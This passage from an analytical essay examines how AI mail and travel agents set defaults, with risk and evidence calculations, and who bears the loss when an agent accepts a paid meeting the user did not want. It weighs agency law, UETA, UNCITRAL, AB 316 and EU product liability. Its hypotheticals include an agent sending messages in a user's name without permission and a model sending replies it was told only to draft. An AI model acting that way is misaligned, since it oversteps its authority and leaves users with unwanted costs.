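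A company that makes a mail agent could pay 2,000 users to consider 50 invitations each, then use their decisions to set defaults for new users. These decisions would be better evidence than approvals clicked in a hurry. But the method still depends on characteristics that predict what people want, and predictions from descriptions alone have so far done worse than assuming that the user is like most people. Users may also object to defaults based on their group. A woman, for example, may resent a rule about her estate that is based on what other women want.

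Both proposals are also mixed rules, because people can reject the default they receive. Unlike OpenAI's, they can replace the shared default based on a person's statistical resemblance to others, before that person has said or done anything.

### Whose attitude to risk

Some users mind risk more than others, so two users can want different things from the agent even if they agree on the benefit of a good acceptance, the harm of a bad one and the chance of each. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask whether an agent should adopt its user's attitude to risk. If the agent is like a representative, it should take the risks its user would take, but if it is more like an off-the-shelf product, the developer can set a level of caution and let customers choose between products.

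Suppose the agent in the earlier calculation instead puts the chance that the user would welcome a meeting at 98%. With a benefit of two minutes and a loss of 60, accepting is worth 0.76 minutes on average, so an agent that can't ask should accept. But a cautious user might give the 2% chance of a bad result as much weight as a 5% chance. Accepting is then worth −1.1 minutes, and the agent should leave the message alone.

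An agent could learn a user's attitude to risk from their behavior, from general questions about risk, or from hypothetical choices. These may not reflect how the user feels about software taking risks, and someone who invests boldly may be very careful about their reputation. The agent also shouldn't adopt an attitude that endangers others. The recruiter may be willing to risk double-booking himself, but the candidates who turn up for the same slot haven't agreed to that risk.

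### How much evidence is enough

The thresholds from the cost calculation also show how strong the evidence about a user has to be. With the lawyer's figures, the agent should leave an invitation alone if there is less than a 25% chance that she would welcome an automatic acceptance, accept if the chance is above 99.2%, and ask in between. If the agent starts from the invented survey, in which 70% of users welcome such acceptances, it should ask unless evidence about the particular user moves the chance past one of those thresholds.

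Evidence is easiest to combine as odds. A 70% chance that the user would welcome an action is odds of 7 to 3. Each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as common the evidence is among users who would welcome the action as among those who would object. The agent needs a combined ratio of 51 to raise the chance from 70% to 99.2% (odds of 119 to 1). It needs evidence seven times as common among objectors to lower the chance from 70% to 25% (odds of 1 to 3).

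The agent might count how many of its drafted meeting acceptances the user sends. Suppose users who would welcome automatic acceptance send 90% of these drafts. Users who object to automatic acceptance also send some, because they want to attend those meetings and object only to the agent answering for them.

| Share of drafts that objectors send | Sent drafts in a row before the agent may accept | Deleted drafts in a row before it stops offering |
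|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 2 |
| 80% | 34 | 3 |

If non-objectors send 90% of the drafts and objectors send 40%, each sent draft has a likelihood ratio of 90/40, or 2.25, and five sent drafts are enough. If objectors send 80%, the ratio is only 1.125, and the agent needs 34 sent drafts. Sending a draft shows that the user wanted the meeting, which is weak evidence that they would let the agent reply by itself. A deleted draft is stronger evidence that they would object, so it outweighs several sent ones.

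These counts are too generous because they treat each draft as independent evidence about a fixed wish. If there is even a 1% chance that the lawyer's circumstances have changed and she would now object, the agent can't be more than 99% sure that she would welcome an acceptance, so it can't reach 99.2% however many drafts she has sent.

Much weaker evidence is enough for less harmful actions. If an unwanted action wastes only two minutes of the user's time, the threshold for acting without asking falls from 99.2% to 75%, and the required ratio falls from 51 to about 1.3. One sent draft would be enough if objectors send 40% of their drafts, but it would take three in a row if they send 80%. OpenAI's division between guidelines and user-level defaults roughly matches this calculation, because a wrong guess about tone is usually easier to correct than an unwanted message.

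An explicit instruction is very strong evidence that a user doesn't object to automatic acceptances, since few people who object would tell their agent to make them. By giving the instruction, the user also decides to accept the occasional bad result, knows that the arrangement exists and can end it. None of this is true when an agent acts on a prediction, even if the prediction is just as accurate. This is the best reason for requiring an instruction before an agent sends messages in a user's name.

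Requiring instructions is inconvenient for the recruiter, who may never get around to writing a rule. The agent can use its prediction to suggest one. After he has sent ten drafted acceptances unchanged, it can ask, "Shall I accept meetings with candidates whenever you're free?" It should change the default only if he agrees.

### A meeting, an insurance policy and a public post

The mixed rule gives different results for the Thursday meeting and for two of the actions in Yan's study. Of the 34 people in that study who decided every step, 12 approved $12 of travel insurance and seven approved a public post about their trip.

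| Action | Shared default | What history can change | What needs an explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the meeting | Draft a reply | The wording, and whether the agent drafts or leaves the message alone | Accepting without asking |
| Buy the $12 insurance | Offer it in the booking plan | Whether the agent recommends or omits it | Under OpenAI's rules, buying it outside an agreed plan |
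| Post about the trip | Don't post | Whether the agent offers a draft | Publishing |

When a new user receives a meeting invitation, the agent drafts a reply. If a lawyer's habits show that she prefers to answer invitations herself, the agent leaves them alone. It accepts invitations on a recruiter's behalf only after the recruiter has agreed to let it.

The insurance is the hardest test for OpenAI's distinction, because here the user's history could be enough to justify buying without asking. Suppose buying wanted insurance does as much good as buying unwanted insurance does harm, and that either effect is four times as large as the burden of a question. The agent should then buy without asking when it is more than 75% sure the user wants the insurance. Suppose also that 70% of people who want the insurance today bought it on their last trip, compared with 20% of those who don't. One earlier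 purchase then raises the chance from Yan's 35% to 66%, and two raise it to about 87%.

On these figures, an agent that required an explicit instruction would ask an unnecessary question after the second purchase. But the question can take very little effort to answer. In the London example, the agent already shows the user a plan before it books, and it can add a line reading "Travel insurance, $12, as on your last two trips", which the user can delete in a second. Buying without asking makes more sense for an agent that books a trip every week for the same person, although by then it could also have offered to make the insurance a standing rule.

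For the public post, the starting probability is about 21%. If a bad post does as much harm, relative to the benefit of a good one, as an unwanted acceptance does for the lawyer, the agent would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 459 to publish without asking. A user's habit of posting about trips can't plausibly be evidence that strong. Many people who enjoy posting want to choose the words, the picture and the moment, and some wait until they are home so that strangers don't learn that the house is empty. The habit does make it sensible for the agent to offer a draft.

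A post can also reveal things about other people. In another OpenAI example, which Clubic describes, a user privately tells the model that she is pregnant and later asks it to write to her colleagues about changing a restaurant. The model should mention only dietary restrictions. It should be just as discreet when writing an invitation to the birthday of a friend who has recently stopped drinking. If a travelling companion has told their employer that they are at home, the user's own willingness to post about the trip is no evidence that the companion would want it made public.

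## Who is responsible when a default goes wrong

An agent that accepts a meeting the user doesn't want can waste the user's money as well as time. Suppose the colleague who asks about Thursday at three is an outside consultant who charges $300 for the hour, even if the lawyer cancels that day. The agent accepts, and the lawyer finds out on Thursday morning. She doesn't want the meeting or the bill.

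There are four questions about responsibility here: whether the acceptance commits her to the consultant, who should end up paying the $300, who is to blame, and who has to put things right. The answers can differ. She may owe the consultant his fee and still have a good claim against the company that sold her the agent. She may also be the only person who can sensibly write to the consultant, even if the mistake wasn't hers.

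Much depends on why the agent accepted. It could have happened in three ways:

- *An undisclosed default.* The mail company shipped the agent with automatic acceptance switched on and didn't tell users.
- *A ticked box.* When she signed up, the lawyer ticked a box labelled "Handle routine replies for me".
- *A prediction.* She had sent thirty drafted acceptances unchanged, and the agent predicted that she would be glad if it sent the next one itself.

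### Whether the reply commits her

If a human secretary had accepted, agency law would decide whether the lawyer owed the fee. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the two main kinds of authority. A secretary has *actual authority* if the lawyer gave it expressly, or if it is implied by the secretary's position, how the two work together, or what an express instruction reasonably involves. *Apparent authority* depends on what the lawyer conveyed to the consultant. If she told him "My secretary keeps my diary" and he reasonably relied on that, the booking binds her, even if she had privately told the secretary to book nobody that week.

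She can also approve the booking afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. If she hears about the meeting on Monday, knows about the fee and sends the consultant an agenda, she has ratified the agent's acceptance. She can't ratify a booking without knowing its important terms. Ratification also covers only that booking, so sending the agenda doesn't give the agent permission to accept the next consultant's invitation.

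AI systems fit this scheme only by analogy. The Restatement treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, though Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that the Restatement limits this to "at present" and cites only one article in support. Some scholars Kolt cites think the case for applying agency law gets stronger as software becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, thinks agency law stops being useful at that point, because a principal isn't liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. A secretary who oversteps may have to compensate the consultant herself, but software has no money. If the lawyer could avoid liability by saying that her agent lacked authority, the consultant would lose his fee unless the mail company paid it.

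Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, therefore advise against applying agency law directly. They use it to identify harms to avoid and goals to meet, and ask how software can meet them. For example, the interfaces that connect an agent to other programs can limit what it can do. A mail program that gives its agent no way to accept a paid booking prevents unauthorized bookings more reliably than an instruction to respect the user's wishes. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) similarly proposes that developers draw on agency law when they train models, without treating the models as legal persons. Most of this work starts from the common law of countries such as the United States and Britain, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) criticizes it for leaving out civil law and other legal systems.

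If the agent is a tool, the consultant's case is simpler, because he can treat the acceptance as the lawyer's own message. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act takes roughly this approach, and every American state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14 of the Act, which the Massachusetts Legislature enacted as its own *Section 14*, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person, or with another electronic agent even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* interprets the Act as covering current agents that buy things for people.

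The lawyer's ignorance of the acceptance is therefore no defence by itself. But Section 14 doesn't turn every automated message into a contract, and ordinary contract law still decides whether "Thursday at three works" accepts a $300 fee. The same words sent to a colleague would normally create no legal obligation.

Section 10 of the Act lets people undo some errors in automated transactions. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) discusses it as a possible remedy for a user whose agent fills a gap in its instructions and takes on obligations the user didn't intend. It probably wouldn't help the lawyer, because it protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with *someone else's* electronic agent, if that agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. It could protect the consultant if he mistyped his fee in a message to the lawyer's agent.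 The Act's official comments leave errors made by the software mostly to the general law of mistake. The acceptance also probably wasn't an error in this sense, since the agent sent what it was designed to send.

In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can enact with or without changes. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, article 7 attributes an automated action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) lists factors that can identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited from the action. The lawyer could argue that she used the agent to sort mail, not to hire consultants. But the acceptance can count as hers even if she didn't know about each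 thing the agent did.

Under an exception in an optional article, the consultant couldn't rely on the acceptance if the lawyer could not reasonably have expected it and he knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. She might meet the first condition if the default was undisclosed. The second is harder to meet, because he saw only an ordinary reply from her address. If he had asked for $30,000 and received an acceptance four seconds later, he would have had more reason to wonder whether she expected it.

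UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability, and its rule doesn't affect any claim the lawyer may have against the company that supplied the system. This seems right, because the consultant can't see her settings and should usually be able to rely on her reply, whatever she and the mail company later settle.

A business that uses a chatbot with customers is in a similar position to the lawyer. Desai and Riedl mention Air Canada, which was liable for wrong advice its chatbot gave a passenger about a price. The lawyer has a better excuse than the airline, because the airline put the chatbot on its own website and could have tested it. That excuse strengthens her claim against the mail company, but the consultant shouldn't lose his fee because of it.

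### Who should bear the loss

Three parties could bear the $300: the lawyer, the mail company that put the agent in its product, and the developer that trained the language model. The main reasons for choosing a party are that it controlled the default, knew what the user wanted, benefited from the action, or could have prevented the loss most cheaply.

The lawyer knows her own wishes best, and she saves two minutes each time the agent sends an acceptance she likes. But she can control the default only if she knows it exists. She could easily have prevented the loss by changing a setting, but nobody had mentioned it, so she had no reason to look for it.

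The mail company chose the default, the wording of the box and the amount of evidence the agent needs before it acts on a prediction. It may know nothing about this lawyer, but it can find out how many users object. Suppose 300 of its 1,000 new users would object, and each of them loses an hour to one unwanted acceptance. Together they would lose 18,000 minutes. Asking all 1,000 users a clear question at sign-up, which takes half a minute to answer, would take 500 minutes. Leaving them all to search their settings for five minutes would take 5,000. Legal economists call the party that can prevent a loss with the least effort the *cheapest cost avoider*, and here that is the company.

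The developer influences how readily the model acts when its instructions don't cover a situation, and it earns money each time the model runs. But it usually knows less about the lawyer than the mail company does, and it may not know that the company switched on automatic acceptance. The developer is more responsible if the mail company told the model to draft replies and the model sent them anyway. In some products, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, one company is both the developer and the seller, so it has no other company to blame. If the lawyer's firm installed the agent and locked its settings, the firm takes over some of the mail company's responsibility.

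Benefit is the weakest of the four reasons, because all three parties gain something, but it still matters for incentives. An agent that can't ask the user should be at least 96.8% sure before it accepts, using the earlier figures of two minutes saved and 60 wasted. Suppose the company receives half the value of each welcome acceptance. If it isn't liable for unwanted ones, it profits from accepting everything, which is far too bold. Full liability would make it slightly too cautious in this example, because it would require 98.4% certainty.

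The company would also become too cautious if it had to pay for unwanted actions but never for missed ones. The recruiter whose agent left a good invitation unanswered also lost something, but he would struggle to prove what the meeting was worth, and his main remedy is to switch products.

The three versions of the reply lead to different answers.

| Version | What the lawyer could have known | Cheapest way to prevent the loss | Who should bear the $300 |
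|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed default | Nothing, until the meeting appeared in her calendar | The company asks at sign-up | The company |
| Ticked box | That the agent would send some replies | The company lists what the box covers | The lawyer if the wording clearly covers paid meetings; otherwise mostly the company |
| Prediction | That the agent drafts acceptances for her | The agent asks before it stops showing her drafts | Mostly the company |

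When the default was not disclosed, the lawyer should bear part of the loss only if she could have reduced it. If she saw the booking on Monday, when cancelling was still free, and did nothing until Thursday, she is largely responsible for the fee.

She ticked the box, but it isn't clear what she agreed to. She may have taken "routine replies" to mean messages like "Thanks, I've received it", while the company meant every reply that fits her calendar. If the agent didn't know which she meant, it might reasonably accept a free meeting with a colleague, but hardly one with a fee. If the text beside the box had said "including meetings that other people charge for", the company could fairly expect her to pay.

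The tick counts for less if the company ticked the box and she left it alone. In four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2006) found that people tend to stay with a default partly because it reveals what policymakers think. The lawyer may similarly have taken the ticked box as advice that automatic replies suit most people. If the company knows that many users regret the setting, it has given bad advice, and her failure to untick the box is weak evidence that she agreed to the risk. People may trust a software company's defaults less than those of a government or an employer, so the effect could be smaller for mail agents.

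In the prediction version, the lawyer approved thirty drafts but never told the agent to stop showing them to her. Her approvals were the evidence, but the company decided that thirty were enough and that they counted even for a meeting with a fee.

### Whether personalization moves responsibility to the user

A company could argue that personalization makes the user more responsible. The agent followed the lawyer's own habits instead of a rule for everyone, and she could have corrected it at any time. By this argument, if she trains the agent badly, she should accept the consequences.

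This argument is convincing only if she knew that her approvals were training the agent. If each approval can widen the agent's powers, she needs to know that before she approves anything. If the agent had asked whether it could send such replies itself and she had said yes, much of the responsibility would have moved to her, at least for the same kind of meeting. Predicting her wishes accurately does not move responsibility to her.

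Without such a question, personalization usually adds to the company's responsibility. With a common default, the company knows that some users will object but not which ones. A personalized agent may have evidence about a particular user. If its records show that she has always discussed fees with consultants before meeting them, the company could have foreseen her objection.

If knowing more about users makes a company more liable, however, it may prefer to know less, and the lawyer would get a crude default that suits her even worse. The company should therefore also answer for objections that it could have foreseen in users as a group. If it switches on automatic acceptance for 1,000 people when a cheap survey would have shown that 300 of them object, it has been careless, even if it doesn't know which 300 they are.

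The developer's share of responsibility changes less. The developer would be responsible if it advertised the model as able to learn users' wishes and the model regularly mistook approval of a draft for permission to send it. If the mail company built the prediction feature itself, the developer bears little responsibility.

### What liability law covers

Recent liability laws deal mainly with harm more serious than an unwanted meeting. California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow but targeted. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025),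 from the office of the bill's sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, refers to cases in which AI drew children into self-harm or suicide.

AB 316 removes one defense but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. If the lawyer sues the mail company, the company can't argue that the agent decided by itself to accept. It can still argue that it didn't cause the loss or couldn't have foreseen it. According to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws, it can also present evidence that other people were partly at fault, which might include the lawyer if she ticked a box without reading it. She would still need a legal ground for her claim, such as a broken contract, a misleading description of the product or negligence. The law also applies to users, so if the acceptance harmed the consultant and he sued the lawyer, she couldn't blame the agent's autonomy either.

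The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The damage must be death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, or the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

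The directive therefore doesn't cover an act that is merely unwanted. A $300 fee is a purely financial loss, which isn't on the list of covered harms, and neither is a lost afternoon or ordinary annoyance. The directive could cover the loss if a user asked an agent to tidy a home computer and it destroyed the family photographs. It probably wouldn't if the lawyer's agent destroyed her case files, because she uses those for work.

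Even the owner of the photographs would have to show that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. This test resembles the reasonable-user standard because it depends on what the public is entitled to expect, not on what one user wanted. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release, which could matter if an agent started deleting files without asking because its user had approved earlier deletions.

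Since neither law gives the lawyer a clear right to her $300, much depends on her contract with the mail company. The contract could require users to review everything the agent produces. This makes sense for drafts, but the lawyer can't review a message that the agent sends without showing her. Alternatively, the contract could make users responsible for everything the agent does in their accounts. That would settle who pays, if consumer law allows it, but she still wouldn't learn from it that automatic acceptance was on, and it wouldn't make her the person who could most easily prevent the loss. Neither term binds the consultant, who never agreed to the contract.

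Businesses that deal with each other regularly have a better chance of settling such matters in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of standard terms for them, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved. The institute adopted separate model rules for consumers' digital assistants in 2025. Separate rules make sense because companies can negotiate over who bears the risk of a surprising order, while a person signing up for a mail agent can usually only accept the terms or go elsewhere.

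### Whom people blame

The party that should pay for a loss isn't always the one to blame. Even if the mail company tested its default carefully, it may still be the best party to cover the losses of the few users who object. In experiments, people also divide blame in ways that would be hard to convert into amounts each party owes.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that adding a developer to a story about a human user and an AI lowered participants' ratings of the user's causal responsibility, significantly so when the AI had a medium degree of agency. Participants held the developer causally responsible, and their ratings of the AI hardly changed. If this carries over to the lawyer, people who hear only about her and her agent will judge her more harshly than people who also hear about the company that chose the default.

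In the same experiments, participants judged a developer that never ran evaluations similarly to one that ignored its evaluation results for profit. This gives a mail company little reason to expect people to excuse it for an objection rate it never measured.

Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) judged scenarios in which an AI behaved badly, and in every scenario some of them also blamed the person dealing with it. They thought people should understand what an AI can and can't do, and several asked why the person hadn't walked away or switched to another system. Others blamed the programmer or developer as the source of the AI's behavior. The complaint about not walking away fits a user who has watched the agent accept unwanted meetings for a month, but not the lawyer on the first Thursday, who didn't know the agent was replying to anyone.

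Many people also blame the AI itself. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with mixed results. Participants who read stories based on publicised AI failures judged the AI more wrong when it had violated a moral rule, but did not judge the organization, programmers or users behind it more wrong. In another experiment, people blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot to a fairly similar degree. In driving studies, people blamed automated drivers less than human ones in one comparison and more in another.

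This matters for compensation because an AI can't pay its share. If a jury found the agent 40% at fault for the $300, someone else would have to cover its $120. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* studies this problem by having mock jurors divide fault first with the AI included and then without it. Including the AI could benefit a company if jurors assigned the agent fault that they would otherwise have assigned to the company. So it makes sense to ask people only about parties that can pay or change something.

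These studies mostly concern harm or obviously bad behaviour. The lawyer's agent behaved politely and did its job correctly, so people might blame it much less, and some might think she is overreacting. To test this fairly, researchers would need to describe the same acceptance with each of the three explanations, then ask participants separately who is to blame and who should pay the consultant.

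### Who has to put it right

The agent should first tell the lawyer what it has done. Kolt quotes a rule from the Restatement that requires human agents to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that they know, or should know, the principal would want. Kolt notes that it is often unclear what an AI system "knows". That is a small problem here because the mail program has a record of the acceptance and the consultant's fee. If it had shown her both on Monday, she could have cancelled for free.

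The lawyer then has to decide whether to keep the meeting, and the consultant needs to hear the decision from her. The agent can draft a cancellation, but it shouldn't send it unless she tells it to, even if it notices that she is annoyed. That would be a second message in her name that she didn't ask for, and she may prefer to attend now that she has to pay either way.

What the company should do depends on which version occurred. If it never disclosed the default, it should tell every user who has the default, since the lawyer is probably not the only one with an unwanted booking. If the box was unclear, it should rewrite the label and ask people who ticked the old one to choose again. If the agent relied on a prediction, the lawyer should be able to see which approvals the agent used and cancel the conclusion it drew from them. Desai and Riedl recommend that agents give explanations so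 that users can reverse mistakes or stop an action before it happens. An explanation such as "I accepted because you approved thirty similar meetings" would show her that the agent had overlooked the fee.

The company also has to avoid harming the recruiter while correcting the mistake. If it responds to complaints by switching off automatic acceptance for everyone, he will lose meetings without knowing why. It should tell him about the change and let him switch the feature back on, with a separate choice for meetings that cost money.
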